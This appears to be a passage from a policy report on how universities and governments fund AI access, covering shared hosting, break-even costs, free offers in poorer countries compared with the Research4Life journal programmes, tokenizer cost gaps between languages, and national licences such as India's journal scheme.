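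The arrangement lets small colleges share a technical team, which is what they find hardest to afford. Frank Würthwein, the centre's director, said that only 14 of California's more than 400 degree-granting institutions were major research universities that might have their own team for this work. But CENIC AIR is better suited to running models than to training large ones. Training Switzerland's public Apertus model took about 6 million GPU hours, which would occupy the whole network for eight months even if CENIC's chips were equally fast.

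California's community colleges have requested $21 million in state funding for next year to build an AI network that relies less on outside companies, at a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions", according to The Santa Barbara Independent's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). The request comes to about $9.50 for each of their 2.2 million students. That is less than the $19 to $24 a year Cal State pays OpenAI for each person covered, but more than the roughly $2 the University of California (UC) pays for basic models. The colleges' network would therefore need to offer more than basic chat to be better value than UC's deal.

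UC is considering a similar network but has not formally proposed one, and Cal State describes its talks with the other two systems as "initial conversations". All three still use commercial providers. Craig Hayward, who advises the community colleges on AI, said that university-designed tools were cheaper and more private but "not quite necessarily as intuitive". Users had to write better prompts to get good results. Repositories also asked every author for a little extra work, and many authors never did it.

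Whalen (2026) reported in *Why are California universities building data centers?* that Hayward also worried student data might leak, even though Cal State's contract forbids OpenAI to train models on it. Keeping the data on campus means one fewer company handles it, but the college must then protect it from hackers, who attack universities too.

UC San Diego already runs open-weight models on its own GPUs. Requests pass through a gateway, software that can send each task to a different model, so the university depends less on any single company. Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026) describes an assistant that uses university records to help students plan their classes. Staff also built a replacement for the passport office's commercial check-in program. These examples probably show the programme at its best, because they come from Brett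 Pollak, a manager who helps run it.

Columbia University built its own chat service but buys most of the models behind it. According to Columbia's *AICoP*, departments pay for what people use, up to a default limit of 50 cents per person per day. Someone who reached the limit every day would cost $182.50 a year, more than UC Davis pays for a ChatGPT Edu seat, but occasional users would cost very little.

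### Why UCSF replaced its own chat tool

UC San Francisco (UCSF), a health sciences university, launched a chat tool called Versa after ChatGPT became popular. More than 60 people from over 18 teams built the Versa platform, according to UC Tech News' *The UCSF Versa AI Tiger Team Wins the Gold AI Impact Award*. About 9,000 people used the chat tool, but in late 2025 UCSF announced that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, would replace it.

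The university's chief information officer, Joe Bengfort, explained the decision in a letter to staff and students, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Coming to UCSF in Early 2026* (Bengfort, 2025). He wrote that they would get the industry's "most advanced AI platform", with safeguards for private data and support for American health privacy rules, but did not mention saving money.

UCSF was giving up a private way it had built to reach a commercial model, not a model of its own. UCSF's *Now Available* explained at Versa Chat's launch that it was a web page for using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI later offered similar privacy in a product with more features, and UCSF would have had to keep adding features to Versa to keep up.

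UCSF kept the part of Versa that a single provider was less likely to replace. Programmers and researchers can still use Versa's API to connect their software to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Bengfort reports in *Open AI's ChatGPT Enterprise* that the old chat tool and its 100 or more custom assistants also stayed open to existing users "until further notice" when ChatGPT Enterprise arrived in February 2026. UCSF's experience is a warning against competing with a provider's chat product, but it is not evidence that hosting an open-weight model fails.

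### The choices between buying and building

Lu and colleagues wrote their framework for governments, but universities and consortia face most of the same choices. The table lists their options, roughly from least to most control.

| Option | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by the token for a provider's model | Quick to start | Data leaves the institution |
| Buy a dedicated copy of a model | Stable version, more privacy | Expensive if few people use it |
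| Connect a bought model to the institution's own files | Answers use local information | Still depends on the model's supplier |
| License a closed model and train it further | Starts from a strong commercial model | The developer must agree |
| Form a partnership with domestic data centres | Data stays in the country | Shared control |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Full control of the adapted version | Needs skilled staff and hardware |
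| Train a model from scratch | Most control | Very high cost and risk |

Governments using the framework judge these options on seven points: national control, privacy and security, cost, economic development, available staff and hardware, fit with local languages and laws, and how quickly the technology is changing. Lu and colleagues do not say how much each point should count, so two governments could apply the framework in good faith and reach opposite decisions. Some of the researchers helped build Apertus or SEA-LION, but they stress that neither country requires people to use its public model for everything.

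Apertus shows how much the case for building a model depends on local circumstances. Switzerland had just launched a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips, and researchers wanted to know whether it could train a large model. DeepSeek and Olmo's developers, who built another open model, both reported costs equivalent to $2 per GPU hour. At that rate, Apertus used about $12 million of computing. Switzerland did not have to buy a new machine to train Apertus, but a country without a suitable supercomputer would have to spend much more.

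A small project can also fail. New York City spent more than $600,000 building a chatbot to answer legal questions, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues suggest that connecting a reliable commercial model to approved documents may be safer in such cases.

They argue for building early because skills take years to develop. A government that only buys AI may end up with nobody who can train or even evaluate a model, a problem they call "capability debt". But waiting also has benefits, since training costs fall and open models improve. A small early investment can avoid part of this dilemma. For example, a set of test questions in local languages can help a government choose a commercial model now and check a home-built one later.

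Lu and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance when to revisit the choice. A university could revisit it when its provider raises prices, an open model first passes the university's own tests, or new rules restrict where the university may send data.

### When running a model pays

Suppose a university would spend $20,000 a month on hardware and staff to host an open-weight model, regardless of usage. Electricity and other running costs would add $0.40 per million tokens. An outside company would charge $2 per million tokens for the same model.

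The university saves $1.60 on every million tokens it processes itself, so it has to process 12.5 billion tokens a month (20,000 ÷ 1.60 = 12,500 million) to recover the $20,000 monthly fixed cost. Above that volume, its own system is cheaper.

Few universities would reach 12.5 billion tokens a month with ordinary chat. The light user from the earlier price comparison makes 100 requests a month and uses 150,000 tokens, so it would take about 83,000 such users to reach that volume. Agents that write software or process records could each use far more. If each used 100 million tokens a month, 125 agents would be enough.

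The price outside providers charge matters just as much. The open-model prices below come from He and colleagues and appear to be averages of the input and output prices per million tokens. The Claude Opus 4.5 price is a weighted average of Anthropic's late-2025 list prices, assuming twice as many input tokens as output tokens. The university's own costs are the same in every row, although larger models would cost more to run.

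| Outside service | Price per million tokens | Monthly use at which own hosting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $11.67 | 1.8 billion tokens |
| The example above | $2.00 | 12.5 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.1, dearest host | $1.16 | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.1, cheapest host that passed the mathematics test | $0.63 | 89 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B, cheapest host that passed the mathematics test | $0.27 | Never |

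The first row applies only if the open model can do the work that the university would otherwise give to Claude. For most tasks, it is fairer to compare running the open model on campus with paying another host to run the same model. The campus is at a disadvantage in that comparison because a commercial host can serve customers around the world and keep its chips busy day and night, while a university's chips may be idle at weekends and overloaded before exams. If the university needs extra hardware for busy periods and its fixed costs rise to $30,000, the break-even in the original example rises to 18.75 billion tokens.

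Outside prices may also fall after the university has bought its equipment. At 15 billion tokens a month, hosting costs $26,000 and the outside service costs $30,000, so the university saves $4,000 a month. If the outside price drops from $2 to $1 per million tokens after a year, the outside service would cost $15,000 a month, $11,000 less than hosting. Over three years, the university would spend $216,000 more than if it had used the outside service throughout. It could limit this risk by renting chips for a few months at a time, even at a higher price.

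Sharing staff lowers both the cost of hosting and the usage needed to break even. If $12,000 of each university's monthly fixed cost pays for staff and $8,000 for hardware, ten universities hosting separately would spend $200,000 a month. If they kept their own hardware but shared a $36,000 support team, as CENIC AIR's members share theirs, the total would fall to $116,000, or $11,600 each. Each would then break even at 7.25 billion tokens instead of 12.5 billion.

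A university may still want to host a model when its usage is below the break-even point, for example to protect patient records or to keep one version unchanged for a long study. At 5 billion tokens a month, its own system would cost $22,000 and the outside service $10,000, so it would pay an extra $12,000 a month for that control. If only a fifth of the work is sensitive, a smaller system might be enough. With fixed costs of $5,000 a month, the university could process those 1 billion tokens on its own system for $5,400 and buy the other 4 billion for $8,000. This would reduce the extra cost to $3,400 a month, and the university would still have a working fallback the next time it negotiates with its provider.

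## Accepting free or discounted access in poorer countries

Few universities in poorer countries (those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income) could spend $20,000 a month to run a model. A free or discounted offer from an AI provider may be the only one they can consider. Publishers have offered such universities free or discounted journals since 2002, so there is a long record of what happens after an institution accepts.

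### How Research4Life works

Research4Life is a partnership between five United Nations agencies, Cornell and Yale universities, and the publishing industry. It began with HINARI, a programme that the World Health Organization and six large publishers set up to give health researchers free or low-cost access to journals. Later programmes covered agriculture, the environment, technology and law. According to the trade news site Knowledgespeak, Research4Life now serves more than 12,000 institutions in 120 countries.

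Only local non-profit institutions can join, and the price depends on their country. The table gives the main rules as listed by STM, the scientific publishers' trade association. The fee figure is from *Eligibility*, a web page by WIPO, the UN agency that runs the technology programme.

| Group | Price per institution | Main ways for a country to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A | Free | The UN lists it as a least developed country; or its national income is at most $200 billion, and it has either an income per person of at most $1,500 or a Human Development Index of at most 0.60 |
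| B | $1,500 a year | Its national income is at most $300 billion, and it has either an income per person of at most $6,000 or an index of at most 0.67 |

The Human Development Index is a UN measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Very small economies can qualify for free or discounted access with higher incomes per person. Publishers don't keep the Group B fees, which pay for training.

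The limits on total national income exclude large countries however poor their people are. An older version of the rules, published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, excluded any country with a national income above $1 trillion. India gets neither free nor discounted access today, although Ghana, where income per person is broadly similar, gets free access.

Yojana Sharma reported for the news site SciDev.Net in 2011 that HINARI had excluded India, along with China, Egypt and Indonesia, from the start because publishers expected to sell journals there. Research4Life added national income to its criteria only in July 2012. Research4Life (2012) explained in a newsletter that the main purpose was to base such exclusions on clear figures from outside the partnership. The change also admitted or readmitted 11 small economies, including Botswana and Mauritius.

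Even a country in Group A may not get every publisher's journals, because each publisher can decide where to offer them. A librarian at the Aga Khan University in Nairobi learned this when her library lost Elsevier's and Springer's journals in 2011. HINARI told her by email that publishers could hold back journals from countries where they had "significant sales or local sales agents".

### Bangladesh in January 2011

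On 4 January 2011, Elsevier withdrew 1,610 journals, including The Lancet and its sister titles, from HINARI's users in Bangladesh. Techdirt's *Publishers Remove 2500 Journals From Free Access In Bangladesh* (2011) quotes a report in the medical journal BMJ that listed withdrawals by four other publishers: Springer (588 journals), Lippincott Williams & Wilkins (299), the American Society for Animal Science (three) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (two). The five publishers withdrew 2,502 journals in total, and Sharma reported that about 100 institutions lost access.

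Springer denied taking part in the new withdrawals. According to Knowledgespeak's *Springer denies having withdrawn free access to journals via HINARI programme*, the company said that Bangladesh had not had its journals through HINARI since 2006, and that institutions there could instead get more than 1,700 of them through INASP, which helps developing countries obtain research. David Prosser of Research Libraries UK repeated Springer's claim that this access was free, but later apologised and explained in *End of Free Access in Bangladesh* (2011) that it was only discounted. Without Springer's titles, the new withdrawals came to 1,914 journals.

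Bangladesh's income per person was still well below HINARI's limit for free access, and the publishers had agreed to stay in the programme until at least 2015, according to Koehlmoos and Smith. On its blog, PLOS quoted HINARI's manager, Kimberly Parker, explaining that withdrawal was not unusual once publishers began to secure "active sales". She said readers could still use the journals at institutions that bought them. Bangladesh was therefore supposed to move from donated access to paid subscriptions and licences.

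Tracey Koehlmoos, who worked at a diarrhoeal disease research centre in Dhaka, told the BMJ that the centre's nearly 300 scientists would lose access even to their own papers. In *Loss of access to global health journals in Bangladesh and beyond* (2011), she wrote that she was grateful to the publishers and worried about seeming unappreciative. After she raised the alarm, colleagues in Kenya and Nigeria told her they had received similar notices.

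The Lancet, which Elsevier owns, published an editorial criticising the withdrawals. By 19 January, about two weeks after the cut-off, Elsevier and the AAAS had restored access. On 28 March, Elsevier opened the Lancet journals to everyone in Bangladesh, whether or not they worked at a registered institution. It extended this to all Research4Life countries the following year.

Koehlmoos was delighted and called the journals "open access" until other researchers corrected her. In *Tracey Koehlmoos on open versus free access* (2011), she explained that a publisher can take back free access, but readers keep open access permanently. She wondered how long the free access would last.

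Bangladesh is still in the programme's Group A nearly 16 years after the withdrawal. But its researchers had unusual advantages in a public dispute, because they published in the journals they had lost access to and editors in London knew them. A small college that lost a free AI service would probably attract less attention.

### Whether free access prepares a market

Critics of HINARI thought publishers were using it to find future customers. Guedon (2011), in another message in *End of Free Access in Bangladesh*, called it a "beachhead" for later sales, because publishers could track how much each country used their journals. *Towards Open and Equitable Access to Research and Knowledge for Development* (Chan, Kirsop and Arunachalam, 2011) suggested that HINARI might prepare countries for national licences and said it bred dependency. Only staff of registered institutions could read the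 journals, and the terms did not let them redistribute articles or analyse the text by computer. Chan, Kirsop and Arunachalam were all trustees of a charity that promotes open access.

Springer accepted part of the charge. Its spokesman, Eric Merkel-Sobotta, told Sharma that the company would pursue a commercial agreement wherever it could, "even if it is for peanuts", and that alternatives to HINARI were available in nine out of ten such cases. Koehlmoos and Smith replied that most of the Bangladeshi institutions using HINARI had no such alternative. Elsevier's spokesman said the company had renewed its commitment because some countries would always be unable to afford journals.

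Springer's statement shows that it would replace free access with sales when it could, as critics had feared, but not that publishers joined HINARI for that purpose. Most of the world's poorest countries have had free access for two decades, and publishers have extended their commitment to 2015, then 2020, then 2025. The risk of losing free access was greatest in countries that were poor enough to qualify but large enough to be worth selling to.

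AI providers can see how people use their products in more detail than publishers could in 2011. A provider could use this data to decide where to start charging, but it could also use it to decide where free access does the most good.

### What free journals did for research

Accepting free or discounted access can bring large benefits. In *Does online access promote research in developing countries*, Mueller-Langer and colleagues (2020) studied OARE, Research4Life's environmental programme, which offered more than 11,500 journals. They examined 36,202 articles from 2,490 institutions in five countries.

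Universities that join such a programme may already be more ambitious than those that don't, so simply comparing the two groups could exaggerate the programme's effect. Mueller-Langer and colleagues therefore combined three comparisons: before and after joining, members and non-members, and environmental fields and other fields.

Suppose environmental scientists at a university go from 10 articles a year to 16 after it joins the programme, while its historians go from 10 to 12. The environmental scientists' increase is four articles larger than the historians'. At a university that never joined, environmental scientists go from 10 to 13 and historians from 10 to 11, a difference of two. The programme's estimated effect is therefore four minus two, or two of the six extra articles a year that the member's environmental scientists published.

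With this method, Mueller-Langer and colleagues found that access raised output by 29.6%, with a 95% range of roughly 19 to 41%. For an average institution, which published seven articles over the whole period, that meant about two more. Articles also cited 8.4% more sources. But the most productive institutions gained the most, while the least productive barely benefited.

Cuntz, Mueller-Langer and colleagues (2024), in *Access to science and innovation in the developing world*, applied the same method to HINARI in 99 countries. Membership increased publications and clinical trials, again mostly at stronger institutions, but it did not lead inventors to cite the institutions' research more often in patents. Three of the five researchers worked for WIPO, which runs one of the Research4Life programmes, though WIPO would not have hoped for the patent result.

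Research4Life's *Impact Report* (2024) advertises increases of 75% in health publishing and 20% in clinical trials. An earlier analysis by an Elsevier employee, described in The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), found that countries with free access had increased their output sixfold since 2002. That figure compares whole countries over time, so it includes the effects of new universities, research grants and better internet connections. Cuntz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Davis that found no effect on research output. The two studies that compare fields within institutions are the most convincing, and they support a real but uneven benefit.

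A free AI service could have a similarly uneven effect. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that cheap AI tools could give poorly funded researchers help with coding and statistics that only elite laboratories used to have. It also lists obstacles, such as unreliable electricity and internet, weaker performance outside English, and dependence on the companies that host the models. A university with those problems may need to spend money before a free service is much use.

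### Publishing fees and the income line

Many publishers waive or reduce article processing charges for authors in poorer countries. The *2026 Geographical (GEO) Discount* from IEEE, a large engineering society, has three levels. The right-hand column shows what an author would pay on a full charge of $3,000.

| Author's country | Discount | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income, such as Ethiopia or Uganda's neighbour Rwanda | 100% | $0 |
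| Most lower-middle-income countries, such as Bangladesh or Kenya | 50% | $1,500 |
| Egypt, India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Vietnam | 25% | $2,250 |
| Richer countries | None | $3,000 |

A country leaves the low-income group when its yearly income per person passes a little over $1,100. In this example, its authors' bill would then rise from nothing to $1,500, more than the average person there earns in a year. The bill rises again when a country becomes upper-middle-income. *Open access and its potential impact on public health* (Strydom, Mellet and colleagues, 2022) described the result in South Africa, where researchers faced charges of €9,500 at Nature and $5,000 at The Lancet.

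In 2024, Elsevier began piloting a more gradual system that sets charges in some journals according to national income per person, as Digital Scholarship reported. Sage has also made the cutoff less abrupt in an agreement with EIFL, a non-profit that negotiates for libraries. Authors in 20 of EIFL's partner countries pay nothing in Sage's fully open-access journals, and those in 11 more have paid half since 2026, according to Knowledgespeak.

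Co-authors can also affect the price. The *Waiver Policy* of Extrica, a small publisher, gives a full waiver only if every author works in a Group A country. If a researcher in Bangladesh writes an article with a colleague in India, which is in neither of the policy's discount groups, they get no discount. Such a rule penalises the international partnerships that many funders encourage.

The number of authors who use waivers may be far smaller than the number who qualify. Some never hear of the waiver, and others see the full charge and choose another journal. Cambridge University Press avoids part of this problem by checking authors' affiliations when they submit an article and applying its support automatically, in hybrid journals as well as fully open ones. An institution offered discounted AI can ask the provider to give staff the discount automatically, so that they don't have to apply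 one by one.

### Free AI subscriptions

AI companies have made their largest free offers to individuals, and several of the best known were in India. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced one with the telephone company Airtel in July 2025. Google followed in October with another telephone company, Jio, and OpenAI began its own offer on 4 November.

| Offer | Who could claim it | Free period | Usual price |
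|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Airtel customers | 12 months | About ₹17,000 a year |
| Google AI Pro | Jio customers on certain 5G plans, starting with those aged 18 to 25 | 18 months | ₹1,950 a month |
| ChatGPT Go | Anyone in India who signed up during the promotion | 12 months | ₹399 a month |

On these terms, the first free years of Perplexity Pro ended in July 2026 and those of ChatGPT Go in November 2026. The earliest Google subscriptions run until April 2027. When the free period ends, users who stay can pay or return to the ordinary free version, which has lower limits. Google's offer also included two terabytes of storage, so people who filled it have a reason to pay even if they prefer another company's model.

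ChatGPT Go allows more messages, images and uploaded files than the free version, but offers less than OpenAI's most expensive plans. OpenAI can also use conversations in personal accounts to train its models unless the user turns this off, whereas by default it doesn't train on conversations in ChatGPT Edu, its plan for universities. A lecturer who puts students' work into a free personal account may therefore share it on terms that the university never agreed to.

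Some governments have made agreements with AI providers for their schools. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a programme with Rwanda's government and ALX, an African training company. The programme was to train up to 2,000 teachers and give those who completed the course a year's access to Claude tools. A teacher could redesign lessons around an assistant in that time, but the access may end before the school has found money to continue it.

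Free AI offers and HINARI favour different countries. Publishers excluded India from HINARI because they could already sell journals there, while AI companies chose it for promotions, probably because it has hundreds of millions of potential customers. A small, very poor country gets free journals because publishers have few sales to lose there, but AI companies have little commercial reason to offer it a promotion.

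Computing costs also limit how much free or discounted access an AI company can offer. At the list prices used earlier, computing for a million light users would cost about $540,000 a year on a small model and $21 million on Claude Opus 4.5. Free access to a basic assistant may therefore last for years, but free access to a frontier model is more likely to be short or tightly limited.

### Four ways to lose access

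Free or discounted access can end, as the US government's $1 ChatGPT deal did after about a year. A fixed end date at least gives an institution time to plan. Bangladesh's researchers had little warning before they lost journal access through HINARI, because the program rested on a non-binding understanding, which publishers could leave when they chose.

**A country can lose access by becoming too rich.** Bangladesh was due to leave the UN's list of least developed countries on 24 November 2026. In October, the UN General Assembly postponed this to November 2029 and gave Nepal a three-year extension too, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). Being on the list is enough to qualify a country for free journals. Bangladesh's national income is well above $300 billion, so under the limits in STM's rules it could lose both free and low-cost access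 when it leaves the list. Research4Life may be more lenient, since Group B already includes Egypt and Vietnam, which also have large economies.

Research4Life created a "Transitional Path" in 2013 for countries that no longer qualified for HINARI, but it covered only local non-governmental organisations and some farm advice centres, not universities. Publishers also had to opt in. A government that accepts discounted AI because its country is poor should therefore agree in advance on what happens if the country is reclassified, for example a price that rises over three years.

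**A provider may not serve the country.** AI companies list the countries where they allow their services, and OpenAI's list has left out Cuba, Iran and North Korea. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API access from China and other places outside its list. Research4Life does include North Korea, in Group A, and Cuba, in Group B. Researchers in an excluded country may reach a closed model by disguising their location, but the provider can close their accounts without notice. An open-weight model they have already downloaded keeps working.

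**The strongest models go only to chosen organisations.** In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

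For most purposes, the restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

Institutions in poorer countries get some of the benefit of such a programme without being in it. If a company chosen for the programme repairs a widely used operating system, a hospital in Malawi is safer once it installs the update. But nobody in the programme is likely to check records software that a local firm wrote for that hospital. If attackers get a similar model before that software is checked, the hospital is exposed, and it can't pay to join the programme.

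Restrictions of this kind may become more common. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Existing models remain on sale, so universities keep the access they have. A long pause may matter more, because organisations with early access could move ahead of everyone else.

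Publishers withheld journals to protect sales, so a library could regain access by paying. Paying doesn't help when an AI provider withholds a model for safety reasons, but a ministry could ask the provider to add a national computer security team or a public hospital network to the group it trusts with the model, and to publish the criteria for joining.

### Questions to settle before accepting

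A university can accept a free offer and still prepare for its end. It should have written answers to these questions first:

- Who holds the accounts? If staff and students sign up individually, the university has no contract to enforce and can't recover their work when they leave.
- What will the service cost afterwards, in local currency? If 2,000 students at an Indian college each kept ChatGPT Go at ₹399 a month, they would pay about ₹9.6 million a year between them. The college should decide in advance whether it would pay any of this.
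- How much notice must the provider give before it ends or changes the offer? Notice of one academic year would let lecturers finish their courses.
- Does access depend on the country's income or on a list of permitted countries? If so, the agreement should say what happens when the country's status changes, including whether existing users keep access for a time.
- Which models are included, and will users get new ones? An offer of "the latest model" is worth less if the provider releases its strongest models only to selected organisations.
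- Do the limits on data use cover prompts, files and records from the free period, even if the university never becomes a paying customer?
- What would staff use the next morning? The university should rehearse the switch before any course depends on the free service, preferably in the languages its students speak.

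## Paying, pooling or building in poorer countries

When a free offer ends, a ministry in a poorer country has three main ways to keep AI in its universities. It can buy a national licence, negotiate a price together with other countries, or help build its own models. Governments and libraries have tried equivalents of all three with journals.

### What AI would cost Kenya

Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, had 699,800 university students in 2025, according to the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' summary *Economic Survey 2026 Facts and Figures* (2026). The cost of giving them all AI would depend on the price Kenya could get. Cal State pays roughly $20 a year for each person covered, and the University of California (UC) pays about $2 for basic models only.

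Individual subscribers in Kenya pay about $5 a month for ChatGPT Go, according to HapaKenya's *OpenAI launches affordable ChatGPT Go plan in Africa* (2025). In the United States, the same plan costs $8 and the standard ChatGPT Plus plan costs $20, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*.

The table compares these prices with Kenya's 2026–27 higher-education budget of KSh163.9 billion (Wanjala 2026, *Education allocation rises by Sh81.8bn to hit Sh784.5bn in 2026-27 budget*). It uses the average 2025 exchange rate of KSh129.30 to the dollar.

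| Price | Per student per year | All students per year | Share of higher-education budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC's | $2 | KSh0.18bn ($1.4m) | 0.1% |
| Cal State's | $20 | KSh1.81bn ($14.0m) | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT Go | $60 | KSh5.43bn ($42.0m) | 3.3% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $240 | KSh21.7bn ($168m) | 13% |

Kenya could find 1.1% of its budget for a licence, but only by spending less on something else. The Cal State price is more than the KSh1.3 billion that the same budget provides for research, science and innovation. The licence would also compete with student loans. *Kenya faces Sh55.8bn higher education funding gap* (Kinyanjui, 2026) reports that the country's loans board got KSh56.3 billion, about half of what it needed for some 1.38 million students. The full requirement averages about KSh81,000 a student, so the price of the licence would support around 22,000 students.

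The number of students is uncertain. KNBS gives 624,600 for 2024, but the education ministry counted 547,092 in the 2024/25 academic year, according to *Why universities are losing students* (Nyaundi, 2026). With the ministry's number, the licence would cost KSh1.41 billion, still more than the research budget.

A price in dollars also adds exchange-rate risk. The dollar averaged KSh109.65 in 2021 and KSh139.85 in 2023, so a licence that stayed at $14 million would have become 28% more expensive in shillings. A ministry can ask for a price in local currency, although the provider may charge more to take on that risk.

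The standard ChatGPT subscription, Plus, is much harder for individuals to afford in Kenya than in the United States. Kenya's national income per person is about KSh27,000 a month. Plus costs 9.6% of that, compared with about 0.3% in the United States, and ChatGPT Go costs 2.4%. People with formal jobs earn about KSh82,000 a month on average, but only 3.3 million of Kenya's 53 million people have one. One month of Plus costs as much as a year of access at Cal State's price, so students in Kenya would gain a great deal if somebody bought access for all of them.

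### Why the same text costs more in some languages

A model divides text into tokens using a fixed list of word pieces called its vocabulary. Developers build this list from large collections of text in which English is usually the most common language. A frequent English word is therefore often a single token, while a word in Telugu or Burmese may take several.

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared translations of the same sentences and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Customers who pay by the token pay proportionally more to use those languages, and long documents reach the model's length limit sooner.

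The gap has since narrowed for many widely spoken languages. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it expanded the tokenizer's vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000 and published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages.

| Language | Tokens before | Tokens with GPT-4o | Compared with English, before | Compared with English, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
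| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

The ratios come from a single greeting, which is a very small sample, but they still matter because newer models use the same vocabulary. Lu and colleagues list it as the vocabulary of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. At these ratios, a tutoring service that spends $100,000 a year on tokens in English would spend about $130,000 in Hindi and $190,000 in Telugu.

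Answers may also be worse in languages that need more tokens. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. The more tokens a model needed per word, the fewer questions it answered correctly. The extra tokens may not cause the mistakes, because a language with little text online tends to be poorly covered by both the tokenizer's vocabulary and the model's training data.

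Kenya's universities teach mainly in English, so this penalty would cost them little. Before signing a contract, a school system that teaches in Swahili or Amharic should measure the penalty by running a few hundred pages of its own textbooks through each model's tokeniser.

### Paying as a nation

India began paying for journals on behalf of its public universities on 1 January 2025. The scheme, One Nation One Subscription, has a budget of almost ₹60 billion (roughly $700 million) for three years and covers 30 international publishers, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. It replaced ten government consortia that each bought journals for their own members. The figures below come from NDTV's *IIT Madras Tops Usage As India's National Research Access Scheme*, except the last row, which is calculated from them.

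| | Ten consortia | National scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | about 2,300 | nearly 5,800 |
| Users | 5.5 million | about 10 million |
| Journals | 8,100 | more than 13,000 |
| Spending per year | ₹8.5 billion | ₹18 billion |
| Spending per user | ₹1,545 | ₹1,800 |

The scheme has kept growing, and the One Nation One Subscription website now lists more than 6,500 member institutions.

Talks with publishers began in 2019. In Times Higher Education's *India journal subscription deal comes up against open access goal*, the higher-education researcher Eldho Mathews, a supporter of the deal, called it "substantially more economical" than individual subscriptions. But India's spending more than doubled, and spending per user rose by about 16%, though each user can read many more journals. The earlier spending total excludes anything universities bought on their own, so the true increase is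 probably smaller.

The strongest argument for the scheme is fairness. Mohammad Nazim, who teaches library science at Aligarh Muslim University, told Times Higher Education that institutions funded by state governments had far fewer resources than those funded by the central government. The scheme gave more than 3,000 institutions access to journals that the consortia had not bought for them.

Users downloaded 113 million articles through the scheme in 2025, at an average cost of about ₹160 each. Strong institutions used it most. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras downloaded 4 million articles, about 200 times the member average. Free access through Research4Life also helped productive institutions most. A national AI licence may do the same unless it comes with training for weaker colleges.

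Six of the 30 publishers accounted for 87% of the downloads, with Elsevier alone at 37%. India could use such figures when its contracts end in 2027 to decide whether it needs all 30 packages. But when a country drops a publisher, every public university loses access to its journals at once, so none can borrow from another.

Before the scheme began, Qamar and Ashraf (2024) questioned whether it would save money, how openly officials had chosen the journals, when private universities would join, and why it left out Indian publishers. Down To Earth's *One Nation One Subscription comes at a huge cost* (2024) also criticized it as outdated, because leading American universities were abandoning Big Deals. The comparison with America is only partly fair. MIT could give up a package because it had years of older issues and money for single articles, while many Indian colleges had never had access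 to the journals.

National AI licences already exist. OpenAI started its Education for Countries programme in January 2026 with Estonia, Greece, the Italian university association CRUI, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore joined in May, according to OpenAI (2026). Of these, only Jordan has recently been in the World Bank's lower-middle-income group. *Global Higher Education Landscape* (2026) concludes that such national or system-wide agreements increasingly determine how universities outside the United States adopt ChatGPT. CRUI's agreement, for example, covers all of Italy's public universities.

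OpenAI's account of the programme includes user numbers but no prices. Lu and colleagues found that governments often keep the details of AI contracts confidential, as libraries once had to with Big Deals. India publishes the total cost of its journal scheme, which ministries negotiating for journals can use as a comparison, while those negotiating for AI have mainly American university contracts to go by.

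The figures from Kazakhstan allow a rough check on whether per-user licences are good value. In the first month, 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts, or about 34 each. At the list prices used earlier for a light user, a year at that rate would cost about 18 cents per person on a small model and $7 on Claude Opus 4.5. The cost could be higher, because use may grow after the first month and lesson planning can involve long documents. But a ministry that expects this level of use should ask for a per-token price as well as a per-seat one.

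### Negotiating across borders

EIFL began in 1999, when George Soros's foundation network wanted affordable electronic journals for libraries in former communist countries and elsewhere. It now works with national library consortia in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. EIFL negotiates a price and licence terms with a publisher, and the libraries in each country then decide whether to accept them. The publisher can reach dozens of countries through one set of talks, including small, poor countries where it would not send a negotiator.

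EIFL's members cannot threaten a publisher with much lost revenue. They get discounts largely because even a very low price is better for the publisher than no sale. A similar group buying AI services could push prices for heavy use down only to about the cost of computing, unless the provider was willing to take a loss as marketing.

No organisation is known to negotiate AI prices across borders in this way. OpenAI's programme signs up countries one at a time, and even CRUI buys for a single country.

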